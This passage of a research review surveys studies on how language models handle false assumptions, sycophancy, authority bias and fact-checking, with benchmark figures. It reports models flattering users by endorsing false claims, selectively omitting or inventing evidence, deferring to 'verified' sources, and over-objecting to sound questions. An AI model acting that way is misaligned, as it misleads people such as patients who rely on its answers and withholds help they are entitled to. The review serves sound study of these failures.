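Microsoft's Bing Copilot barely changed, going from 23% to 28%. It searched the web before answering, and Kaur and colleagues suggest that it kept finding the same pages however the user worded the request. Searching helped much less with 166 claims that the researchers had made up, perhaps because no web page contradicted them. One was that a liquid-only diet helps people manage depression. When the user demanded an article, Bing Copilot supported 71% of the made-up claims, GPT-4 84% and ChatGPT 88%.

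ChatGPT also supported more of the true claims when the user asked for a report (90%) than when the question was neutral (72%). If supporting a claim counts as calling it true, ChatGPT's d′ was about 1.2 in both cases, while its criterion, c, moved from roughly zero to −0.67, a strong leaning towards "true". The wording therefore made ChatGPT readier to support claims but hardly affected how well it separated true ones from false ones.

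### Does reasoning help?

Three years later, Sathyanathan and colleagues tested whether reasoning models are better at noticing false assumptions. They reused Kaur's health claims and five levels of presupposition, and added 693 scientific claims and 10,418 claims from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements drawn from Wikipedia. They tested six models on the resulting set of about 13,000 claims: GPT-OSS 20B, two sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

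Each model answered with reasoning on and with reasoning off (or at a minimum, for GPT-5 Mini). This tests the effect of reasoning more fairly than Barkett and colleagues' hotel-review study, which compared different models.

GPT-OSS 20B also judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was neutral. To check its judgements, three people labelled 400 replies, and at least two of them agreed on 397. Against these labels, the judge's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.93, but only 0.80 on neutral replies. Using one of the tested models as the judge could have biased the results, but a second judge from the Qwen family largely agreed with the first.

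Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy. Its results at each level were as follows, with claims about the Great Sphinx of Giza, which is west of the Nile, as the example:

| Level | What the user writes | False claims rejected, reasoning off | False claims rejected, reasoning on | True claims supported, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Is the Sphinx east of the Nile? | 82.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
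| Mild presupposition | I've heard that it is. Tell me more. | 77.7% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Unequivocal presupposition | This is widely accepted. Give me more evidence. | 74.6% | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| Writing request | Credible sources say so. Help me write an article confirming it. | 62.2% | 70.3% | 88.9% |
| Writing demand | Compile a report confirming it. | 45.3% | 58.8% | 91.4% |

With reasoning on, the model rejected 84% of false claims when the question was neutral but only 59% when the user demanded a report. It also supported more of the true claims when the user demanded a report, so its overall accuracy fell less, from 81% to 74%. As with ChatGPT in 2023, much of the change came from the model agreeing more often, whether or not the claim was true.

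With reasoning on, the six models failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five levels. At the strongest level, they failed to challenge 37 to 70%. These figures include neutral replies, which neither support nor reject the claim.

The averages also overstate the effect of presuppositions, because they include the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing. The models left 15 to 21% of the false claims unchallenged even in neutral questions, probably often because they didn't know the answer. Players had written four-fifths of the claims to be hard to judge, so the models would probably fail less often on everyday misconceptions.

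### Agreeing or following instructions?

The top two levels also change the task. A user who demands a report confirming a claim is asking for a one-sided document, and a model may write it to follow instructions without treating the claim as true, as a hired speechwriter might. The steep drop at the bottom of the table could therefore reflect models following instructions as much as believing the claim.

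The first three levels are better evidence because the user is still asking for information. In the six models with reasoning on, the share of false claims rejected fell by 8 to 15 percentage points from the neutral question to the unequivocal presupposition, and by 16 to 49 points from the neutral question to the writing demand. For most of these models, more than half of the drop came only when the user asked for writing. The third level is also an imperfect comparison, because its example asks for evidence in favour of the claim. But a mild presupposition, in which the user has only heard the claim and wants to know more, still lowered rejection by 5 to 10 points.

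This distinction matters less to the person reading the model's article. Someone who believes the claim and wants material to convince his relatives will get an article that appears to confirm it, whatever led the model to write it. The same article may be harmless to someone who knows the claim is false and is preparing for a debate. The tests can't distinguish these users, and often a model can't either.

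### What goes wrong in the reasoning

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the effect varied by model. In the smaller Qwen model, it raised accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67% and lowered accuracy on true ones from 77% to 70%, so part of the apparent improvement came from a greater tendency to reject claims, whether true or false. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly all the gain came from higher accuracy on true claims. When a user asked Flash for help with an article, it rejected fewer false claims with reasoning on (68%) than off (74%).

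Reasoning also made neutral replies rarer. This improved accuracy on claims that were simply true or false, but reduced it on the small set of partly true claims, where a neutral reply counted as correct. Flash's accuracy on those fell from 18.5% to 5%. Sathyanathan and colleagues noticed that replies written after reasoning sounded more confident and persuasive, so users may find the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

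To see how these mistakes arose, they read the reasoning behind 240 replies that supported a false claim, 30 each from GPT-OSS 20B and the larger Qwen model at each of the four levels that contain a presupposition. In 57% of the replies, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning, but this doubt often disappeared before the user saw the answer. In 82% of the cases where it expressed uncertainty, the model then made small factual errors while gathering supporting evidence, and later steps built on those errors until the conclusion looked well supported.

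In 43% of the failures, the model chose evidence selectively, left out facts that contradicted the claim, or misrepresented them. Sathyanathan and colleagues call this deceptive behaviour. That term may be too strong for the writing requests, where a one-sided selection is roughly what the user asked for. About 12% of the failures contained invented evidence, nearly all of it at the two writing levels. Those levels supplied half of the sample, so about a quarter of their failures involved fabrication. This is a problem even in writing requests, because a user who wants a one-sided argument still needs real sources.

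### Cancer questions

Medical tests use longer and more personal questions, which make a false assumption easier to miss. Before building their test, Zhu and colleagues asked three cancer physicians to rate replies to 25 questions from the website of CancerCare, a support organisation. The physicians didn't know whether a model or a licensed social worker had written each reply. On average, they gave GPT-4-Turbo 4.13 out of 5, two other models 3.91 and 3.57, and the social workers 3.20. But the physicians noticed that the models often answered a question without correcting the patient's misunderstanding.

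The researchers then collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had language models write patient questions that assumed the myths were true. In one question, the nephew or niece of a man with colorectal cancer asked how their uncle could manage socially with a permanent colostomy bag, although surgeons can often avoid one. The model that wrote each question then answered it, and GPT-4o checked whether the answer acknowledged the false assumption. The researchers kept only questions whose answers did not. Physicians reviewed 888 of these questions and approved 585.

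| Model | False assumptions fully corrected |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% |

These rates don't measure how often models correct patients in general, because Zhu and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already got wrong. About half of the original candidate questions came from runs against GPT-4o, which largely explains its score. The three best models weren't used in the selection, so the comparison is fairer to them, but they were still tested on questions that earlier models had got wrong. Fact-checking archives are a similarly skewed sample of false news.

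Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the failures well. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 92% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on medical exams, yet corrected only 41% of the false assumptions. Zhu and colleagues tried a system in which several simulated doctors, all run on GPT-4o, discussed each case before answering. This system did worse than GPT-4o alone. The researchers suggest that the role-play encouraged the simulated doctors to continue the conversation without examining its premises.

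All the models did badly when the user assumed that no treatment was possible or that a side effect was inevitable. These assumptions may also do patients the most harm, since someone who thinks treatment is hopeless may never ask a doctor about it.

The physicians found no false presupposition in 150 of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly objected to only 4% of these. Its mistakes were therefore mostly failures to object to false presuppositions. When told to be careful about false assumptions, the model corrected far more of them but also objected to sound questions more often.

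A model can also warn about a false assumption and then answer as if it were true. Health Tech World describes a test in which researchers asked chatbots to name alternative therapies that work better than chemotherapy. The chatbots usually began with a suitable warning that such therapies can be harmful and may lack scientific support, but then listed some anyway, including acupuncture and "cancer-fighting diets". A few chatbots named clinics that oppose chemotherapy. A lenient evaluator might count the warning as a correction, even though a frightened patient might remember the list.

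### False details in clinical prompts

Doctors who use language models can introduce false information too, for example by pasting in patient notes that contain a mistake. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model can repeat fabricated details from a prompt and add to them. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) cites a study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues whose title calls language models "highly vulnerable" to such attacks in clinical decision support.

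A model with good medical knowledge should notice when a note names a disease that doesn't exist, but it usually can't tell that a blood pressure reading is wrong, and neither could a doctor who had only the note. A fair test has to use errors that medical knowledge can reveal, or at least report the two kinds separately, so that it doesn't count reasonable trust in a medical record as a failure.

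### Newer models and nonsense questions

Results from 2026 vary enormously between companies. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions that use real terms from fields such as law, finance and medicine but make no sense. Three models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports rates of clear pushback from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning level:

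| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent version) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |

OpenAI's models improved considerably between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, while Google's score fell between its last two releases. Arena found that more reasoning didn't reliably help and that it worsened performance in several model families. This may not conflict with the modest gains that Sathyanathan and colleagues found. Reasoning gives a model a chance to recall a fact such as where the Sphinx stands, but it can't help in that way when a question is incoherent and has no right answer.

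The test has weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top scorer, is also one of the three judges, and the judges agree only about 80% of the time. Every question is nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Adding sensible questions, like the 150 in *Cancer-Myth*, would identify such a model. *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis' critique of the method, adds that the scoring rewards a blunt style of reply as well as the ability to detect nonsense. A model that notices the flaw but still tries to help gets only partial credit.

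Gostev would probably answer that such help often undoes the objection. In an example from his talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a Claude Sonnet model rejected a proposed measurement as meaningless, while Gemini objected to it and then supplied a rationale for using it. The chatbots that warned about alternative therapies also went on to list them, much as Gemini did. Partial credit seems right in these cases, though it would be too harsh for a reply that corrected the user and then answered a sensible version of the question.

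Anthropic also tests its Claude models on false premises. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7% of them, Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and Mythos Preview 80.0%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's published results. CCStartup's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives a figure of 77.2% for Opus 4.7. Even the best of these models failed to reject about one false premise in five. Anthropic made the test harder than earlier versions, so the scores don't show how much Claude has improved over the years.

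More pushback isn't always welcome. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, except for what it calls "wet blanket" responses. GPT-5.4's 48% on nonsense questions may not predict well how OpenAI's GPT-6 models would do, because they are newer than any OpenAI model in these tests and did well in Basta and colleagues' study of disputed answers.

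## Why do models accept a claim in one setting and reject it in another?

Language models often accept a false claim when a user builds it into a question, yet they reject many true claims when asked to check them. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reports both errors in Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model answered 100 questions from *Cancer-Myth*, each resting on a false assumption, and ignored or reinforced that assumption in 69 of them. When the researchers presented assumptions on their own and asked the model to label each one true or false, it rejected 93 of the 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones.

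When checking claims, Gemini therefore had a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion, c, of about +0.96, a strong bias towards answering "false". An unbiased judge with the same d′ would classify about 70% of true claims and 70% of false claims correctly. The model had the same information about cancer in both tests, so the difference must come from the task.

### Habits of conversation

People seldom interrupt a conversation to dispute an assumption. If a colleague says she has to leave early because her sister is visiting, someone who didn't know she had a sister will usually just accept that she does. Linguists call this accommodation. It saves time, and a model that learns to predict human conversation should pick it up. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) explain models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs in terms of accommodation and epistemic vigilance. Epistemic vigilance is the checking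 of messages and their sources, which Sperber and colleagues described in people.

If habit is the cause, a model will sometimes accept a claim despite having information that counts against it. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, looked for such cases in five small open models. The test used 500 sound questions and 500 with false assumptions, all from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models' confidence in their answers barely distinguished the two kinds, scoring 0.49 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Probes that read the models' internal states scored 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 for a program that used only the words in the question.

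The models' internal states thus contained some information about false assumptions that their confidence didn't reflect. The signal was modest, though, so the models probably missed many of the assumptions because they lacked the relevant knowledge. Medical studies also suggest that models can recognize a problem without acting on it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara et al., 2026) found that models often fail to redirect a patient's question even when they detect its faulty premise. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models complied with illogical requests despite having the knowledge to challenge them.

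Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) found that models have some vigilance, in the form of a basic sensitivity to speakers' motives. Models may not apply it when a user asks an ordinary question. But a model that had learned to please its users would behave in much the same way, so these results can't show whether the cause is habit or training.

### Training that rewards agreement

In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model will learn to agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be picked in existing preference data.

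Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns this preference into more agreement with false beliefs. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user earns one reward and every answer that corrects him earns another. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

where the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is how strongly training pursues reward over staying close to the original model. In the standard model of such comparisons, e^(reward gap) is simply the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If raters prefer it 60% of the time, those odds are 1.5.

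Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time before this training. That share rises to 39% with β at 1 and to 76% with β at 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a strongly sycophantic model if training optimizes for it strongly enough. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7% with β at 5. Amplification is weakest where the original model answers consistently, which may be one reason models rarely endorse very well-known falsehoods.

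Strong training can make a model agree more often even when corrections earn higher rewards on average. This can happen when a few agreeing answers earn extremely high rewards, because the training favours those answers. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tested.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. It leaves whatever sycophancy the model had before. Their definition also covers only prompts that contain a false belief, so a developer has to know which prompts those are to apply it.

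Wording also affects whether a model agrees with a claim. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises research in which first-person opinions swayed models more than third-person ones, whatever expertise the user claimed. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on moral dilemmas, comparisons of answers and open debates. The models mostly agreed more with a position when the question leaned towards it than when it leaned away. Claude Haiku was a partial exception, because strongly worded questions on contested topics sometimes seemed to push it the other way. Many of the study's questions have no agreed right answer, so its results are not error rates.

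*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models treat the same answer differently in a conversation and in a side-by-side comparison. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the study used cases where another model had reached a different answer. In the conversational version, a user proposed the rival answer after the model had given its own. In the judging version, the model saw both answers together and was asked to choose the more accurate one. Models endorsed the rival answer more often when it came from a user.

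The models also gave way more often when the rebuttal included reasoning, even if the reasoning was wrong. Casual remarks such as "I think the answer is C" swayed them more than formal critiques did. This fits with models being trained on approval, since a casual remark adds an opinion but little evidence. But the formal critiques explicitly asked the model to assess the reasoning, which may have prompted it to check. In about half of the cases the model's first answer was wrong, so giving way was often right.

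### Trusting a source is different from agreeing with a user

Claims also reach a model through web searches and other tools. *Authority Bias in Language Models* compared two notes that endorsed the same wrong answer to a trivia question. One attributed the answer to "the verified source", and the other came from a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of the eight models, the note citing the source changed 45 to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Most of the models followed the source more than the user. OLMo-2 responded similarly to both, and neither note made Gemini 3.1 Pro more likely to give the wrong answer. The five open models adopted the wrong answer least often after a hedged suggestion and most often when it was attributed to a "verified" source, so their answers depended partly on how authoritative the note sounded.

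The researchers then tested whether the two kinds of deference have the same internal cause. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers for prompts with a source's note, subtracted the average for prompts without one, and treated the difference as a "source signal". They calculated a "user signal" in the same way. Then they removed one signal at a time while the model was answering. In Qwen3.5, the share of wrong answers that followed each note changed as follows:

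| Signal removed | Following the source | Following the user |
|---|---|---|
| Source signal | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| User signal | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
| Signal for the model's usual role as an assistant | 0.0 points | −0.4 points |

Each removal mainly affected the matching kind of deference. GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 showed the same pattern, but OLMo-2 didn't. The researchers chose settings that produced large effects, so the measured sizes may be too high, but that choice wouldn't easily explain why the same pattern appeared in three models.

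Training a model to resist its users' claims may therefore leave it just as likely to accept those on a misleading web page. Basta and colleagues' good results for GPT-6 models concern disputes with users and may not apply to search results.

Some deference to sources is sensible, however. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that correctly states a museum's closing time, then changes its answer because a web page gives a different "verified" time. Museums change their hours, and a model usually can't know about a change without looking it up. Trivia answers seldom change, so abandoning a correct one is more clearly a mistake. A better test would include sources that are right when the model is wrong, because a model that ignored every source would do well on a test where the sources were always wrong.

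### Repetition within a prompt

Repetition makes claims seem truer to people, and it might do the same to models. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3. Both groups rated statements as truer if they had already rated the same statements for something else, such as interest. Repetition didn't raise either group's other ratings, and it didn't raise their truth ratings if the first task had also been to rate truth.

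Not all newer models accept a claim in one setting and reject it in another. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether repeating a statement raised its truth ratings in particular or made models rate it higher on everything, which psychologists call a mere exposure effect. They had four models act as social media users and scroll through five short news feeds. One statement appeared in every feed, among others that appeared once. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. The researchers repeated this with 100 statements and different feeds, and collected 336,000 ratings.

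| Model | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | An illusory truth effect, though other ratings rose too |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | A mere exposure effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Slightly higher truth ratings, but lower ratings on other scales |
| GPT-5-nano | No effect on truth ratings, and mild scepticism towards repeated content |

In the three models whose truth ratings rose, the increase was larger for statements they otherwise rated as less true. This raises a concern about misinformation, but all four models are small, and the result may not hold for the larger models most people use. The set-up could also have produced some of the effect. The models commented on or reshared posts before rating them, and a model that has already shared a claim may rate it higher because a higher rating is consistent with its earlier output.

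Repetition probably explains little of this difference, because a user usually states a false assumption only once. It could matter more in long conversations, or when a web search returns several pages with the same copied mistake.

### Why a model rejects true claims when it checks them

Telling a model to look for false assumptions can make it object to sound questions too. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with false assumptions and 120 sound ones. When simply asked to answer, the model explicitly challenged none of them. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false assumptions but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case denying that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, challenged 76% of the false assumptions and 78% of the sound questions, so it couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart.

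Whether models leaned towards accepting or rejecting presuppositions depended on the instruction. When Wagner asked models directly whether a question's premise was sound, they mostly said it was. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and questions with false assumptions 0.84. When Wang and colleagues asked the same model to label cancer assumptions true or false, it accepted only 18 of the 116 true ones. The questions differed too, but Wang and colleagues go too far in citing Wagner's work as evidence that models have a strong prior towards rejecting presuppositions, true or not. A model with a fixed prior towards rejection shouldn't have approved nearly all of Wagner's questions.

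Wang and colleagues think that models reject assumptions they can't verify. Their prompt allowed only the answers "true" and "false", so a model that was unsure had to guess, much as people did in Street's forced-choice experiments. A request to check facts implies that some claims may be wrong, so informed guessing, as Street describes it, could explain why models lean towards "false". Nobody has tested this directly, but a study could add an "unsure" option and see whether the wrongful rejections disappear.

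The models leaned less towards "false" when the facts were easier to verify. On simple questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, Gemini rejected 92% of the false assumptions and accepted 74% of the true ones. Science Media Centre Spain reports that, in tests by Suzgun and colleagues, recent models answered more than 90% of plain true-or-false questions correctly.

Neither reasoning nor web search led Gemini to accept more true assumptions in cancer questions. It accepted 25 of the 116 with reasoning on, down from 38, and 36 with web search but no reasoning. Retrieved passages helped some smaller models. Llama-3-8B, for example, accepted 26 without passages, 49 with a few relevant ones, and 19 with all of them.

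### Correcting a belief when the user asked about something else

Models can also check whether a claim is true when the question doesn't call for it. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by the question "Do I believe that X?", in *Belief in the Machine*. The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, their 2025 paper, extended the test to 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

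Sycophancy can't explain these errors, because a model that agreed with the user would have been right. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, argue that the models confuse the question they were asked with the question of whether the claim is true. They tested ten open models and examined a sample of their reasoning. When the claim was false, 25% of answers were right if the model had checked the claim in its reasoning, compared with 76% if it hadn't.

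Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions to test whether fact-checking causes the mistakes, which that comparison alone doesn't prove. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when the prompt forbade fact-checking, and fell to 37.2% when the prompt required it. The models could therefore do the task, but they often fact-checked the claim instead.

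Small changes of wording also had large effects here. The models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points less accurate on true claims than on false ones with "I seriously doubt". Five of the larger models handled "I am 80% confident" well, but "I am 100% confident" lowered their accuracy on false claims by 18 to 48 points. A user's certainty can prompt a model to check a claim in this task, although *Authority Bias in Language Models* cites research in which professed certainty tends to increase sycophancy in other tasks.

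The mistake is awkward in an assistant that takes notes or helps people describe their own thoughts. But the instruction that fixes it would be harmful in a medical chatbot, where a patient may need a false belief corrected more than she needs it recorded accurately.

### What it costs to catch more false assumptions

Wang and colleagues compared methods for getting models to notice false assumptions in questions, and found that the methods that caught more of them usually did worse on sound questions. They scored answers from 1 to 5, where 5 meant clearly correcting the false assumption or, if the question was sound, answering normally without raising needless doubts.

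Which method is best overall depends on how common false assumptions are. The researchers read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and judged that about 13 contained one. They then weighted the scores accordingly:

average score = (0.13 × score on false assumptions) + (0.87 × score on sound questions)

Suppose 13% of questions contain a false assumption. A hypothetical trusting method that scores 2 on those questions and 4.8 on sound ones would average 4.44. A suspicious method that scores 4.5 on questions with false assumptions and 3 on sound ones would average 3.20. The suspicious method gains 2.5 points on each question with a false assumption but loses 1.8 on each sound one, so it has the higher average only if more than about 42% of questions contain a false assumption.

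A sample of 100 questions is compatible with a real share of false assumptions anywhere from about 8 to 21%, and Wang and colleagues note that the share may be higher in medicine or law. Two other collections of natural questions had 21% and 25%. All these figures are well below the 42% at which the suspicious method would break even, but that threshold gives equal weight to points lost on sound questions and on questions with false assumptions. With 13% false assumptions, the suspicious method would come out ahead if each point on those questions mattered about five times as much. That seems quite possible for a question that wrongly assumes nobody treats advanced lymphoma.

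Gemini 3 Flash's results on *Cancer-Myth* without added evidence show how large the trade-off can be. The averages below come from the score distributions that Wang and colleagues report.

| Method | False assumptions | Sound questions | Average at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Look for errors, then answer | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
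| List the assumptions and check each one | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| Decide whether any assumption is false, then answer | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Use a prompt tuned only on false assumptions | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly works best on a realistic mix of sound questions and questions with false assumptions. But in their results, the prompt tuned on both kinds does equally well overall and corrects many more false assumptions, while doing only slightly worse on sound questions. An automatic system wrote that prompt by repeatedly revising it and keeping the versions that scored well. Gemini itself graded the answers during tuning and in the final test, so the prompt may partly reflect Gemini's preferences as a grader. Still, the result suggests that some of the harm comes from developing methods only on questions with false assumptions, where a model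 can score well by objecting every time.

A model's errors can even change direction. When Gemini first decided whether a question contained a false assumption, it scored 4.70 on questions that did and 1.21 on questions that didn't. With web search added, the same method scored 2.14 and 4.96, so Gemini went from objecting to almost everything to letting most false assumptions pass.

A more promising approach is to ask a model to challenge a question only when something suggests the question is flawed. Wagner used a probe of Llama's internal state to select 35% of the questions and told Llama to look for false assumptions only in those. Llama then challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 74% and 57% when it received the instruction for every question. If 13 questions in 100 contained a false assumption, the selective method would produce about 5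 justified objections and 12 unjustified ones, compared with about 10 and 50 without selection. Users would see far fewer false alarms, but most of the objections would still be wrong.

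## How reliable are language models as fact-checkers?

Language models usually recognise a false claim if they can find a fact-check that debunks it. They do worse on claims that are only a few days old or partly true, and on pictures and videos. Many people use them for fact-checking anyway. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes a poll in which 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, named checking claims as a purpose.

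Fact-checking involves deciding exactly which claim to check, finding evidence, judging how much to trust each source, and giving a verdict. A model can fail at any of these steps, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show where it failed.

### Choosing the claim

When someone asks a chatbot whether a claim is true, their wording can affect the verdict. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of German claims that stated the same facts in kinder or harsher words, much as one politician's "tax relief" is another's "tax giveaway". Judgmental words changed the verdicts of six language models more than the political leaning of the claim did. A few of the models also tended to favour one political side, and telling them to be objective didn't correct this.

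The meaning of a claim can also depend on its date. "Unemployment is at a ten-year high" was true in the United States in 2010 and false in 2019. Pictures and videos are even harder to check, because the claim is often in the caption. A video of a burning building may be genuine footage of a different fire. A user who asks "is this real?" could mean either the footage or the caption.

### Finding evidence

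*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, checked the claims between 2007 and 2024 and rated each one True, Mostly true, Half true, Mostly false, False or Pants on fire. The models could also answer "Not enough information".

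Choosing among six labels is much harder than choosing between true and false. A random guess is right one time in six instead of one time in two, and neighbouring labels differ only by degree. For example, a Half true claim leaves out important details, a Mostly false one ignores critical facts, and a Pants on fire claim is both false and ridiculous. A model gets no credit for picking the label next to the right one. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the researchers merged the labels into true and false. With all six labels, it matched PolitiFact on 47% of Mostly true claims, its best result, and on only 10% of True ones.

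The main measure in the study is macro F1. For each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matched. Macro F1 is the average over the six labels, with a maximum of 1. The researchers tested models alone, with web search, and with "curated evidence", which consisted of short summaries of PolitiFact articles from a searchable database. The scores below are for six summaries per claim:

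| Model | Alone | With web search | With curated evidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
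| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 | not tested |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | not tested | 0.90 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | not tested | 0.84 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

The models did very badly on their own. GPT-4o labeled 27% of the claims correctly. PolitiFact had rated 31% of them False, so always answering "False" would have been more accurate. The test was harsh in some ways, though, because the models were told who made each claim but not when, and an answer of "Not enough information" could never match a rating.

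Reasoning made little difference. Where it helped, it raised the score by 0.06 on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with it.

Web search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score, but it lowered the scores of both Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the Thinking version in none, so the Gemini models may have made little use of the search results. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim it was checking, so much of its improvement probably came from looking up PolitiFact's rating. Looking up a rating is useful to someone who wants to check an old rumour, but it doesn't show that the model can weigh evidence on a claim that nobody has rated.

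The curated evidence made this lookup even easier. Every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims, the six summaries supplied included the one for that claim. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't establish this, because a model could score well by copying the verdict from the summary. A better test would remove the verdicts, or supply only evidence available before PolitiFact published its article.

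The smallest Llama model scored only 0.38 even when it was given the verdicts to copy. GPT-4o, with both search and summaries, correctly labelled 64% of the Pants on fire claims and probably labelled most of the rest False. That mistake matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether to believe a claim, so the six-label scores understate how useful the models would be to her.

### Current claims

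Most of the PolitiFact claims were years old. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, warns that models could do worse on breaking news, when information is incomplete or changing quickly.

Three tests in 2026 covered more current questions. Journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about suspicious content circulating online. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examined chatbots' answers to questions about voting in the United States.

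| Test | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard | 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran | Six chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time |
| Full Fact | New images, videos and claims | 39 major errors in five months, out of an unstated number of answers |
| ISD | Voting | 29% of answers incomplete, inaccurate or outdated |

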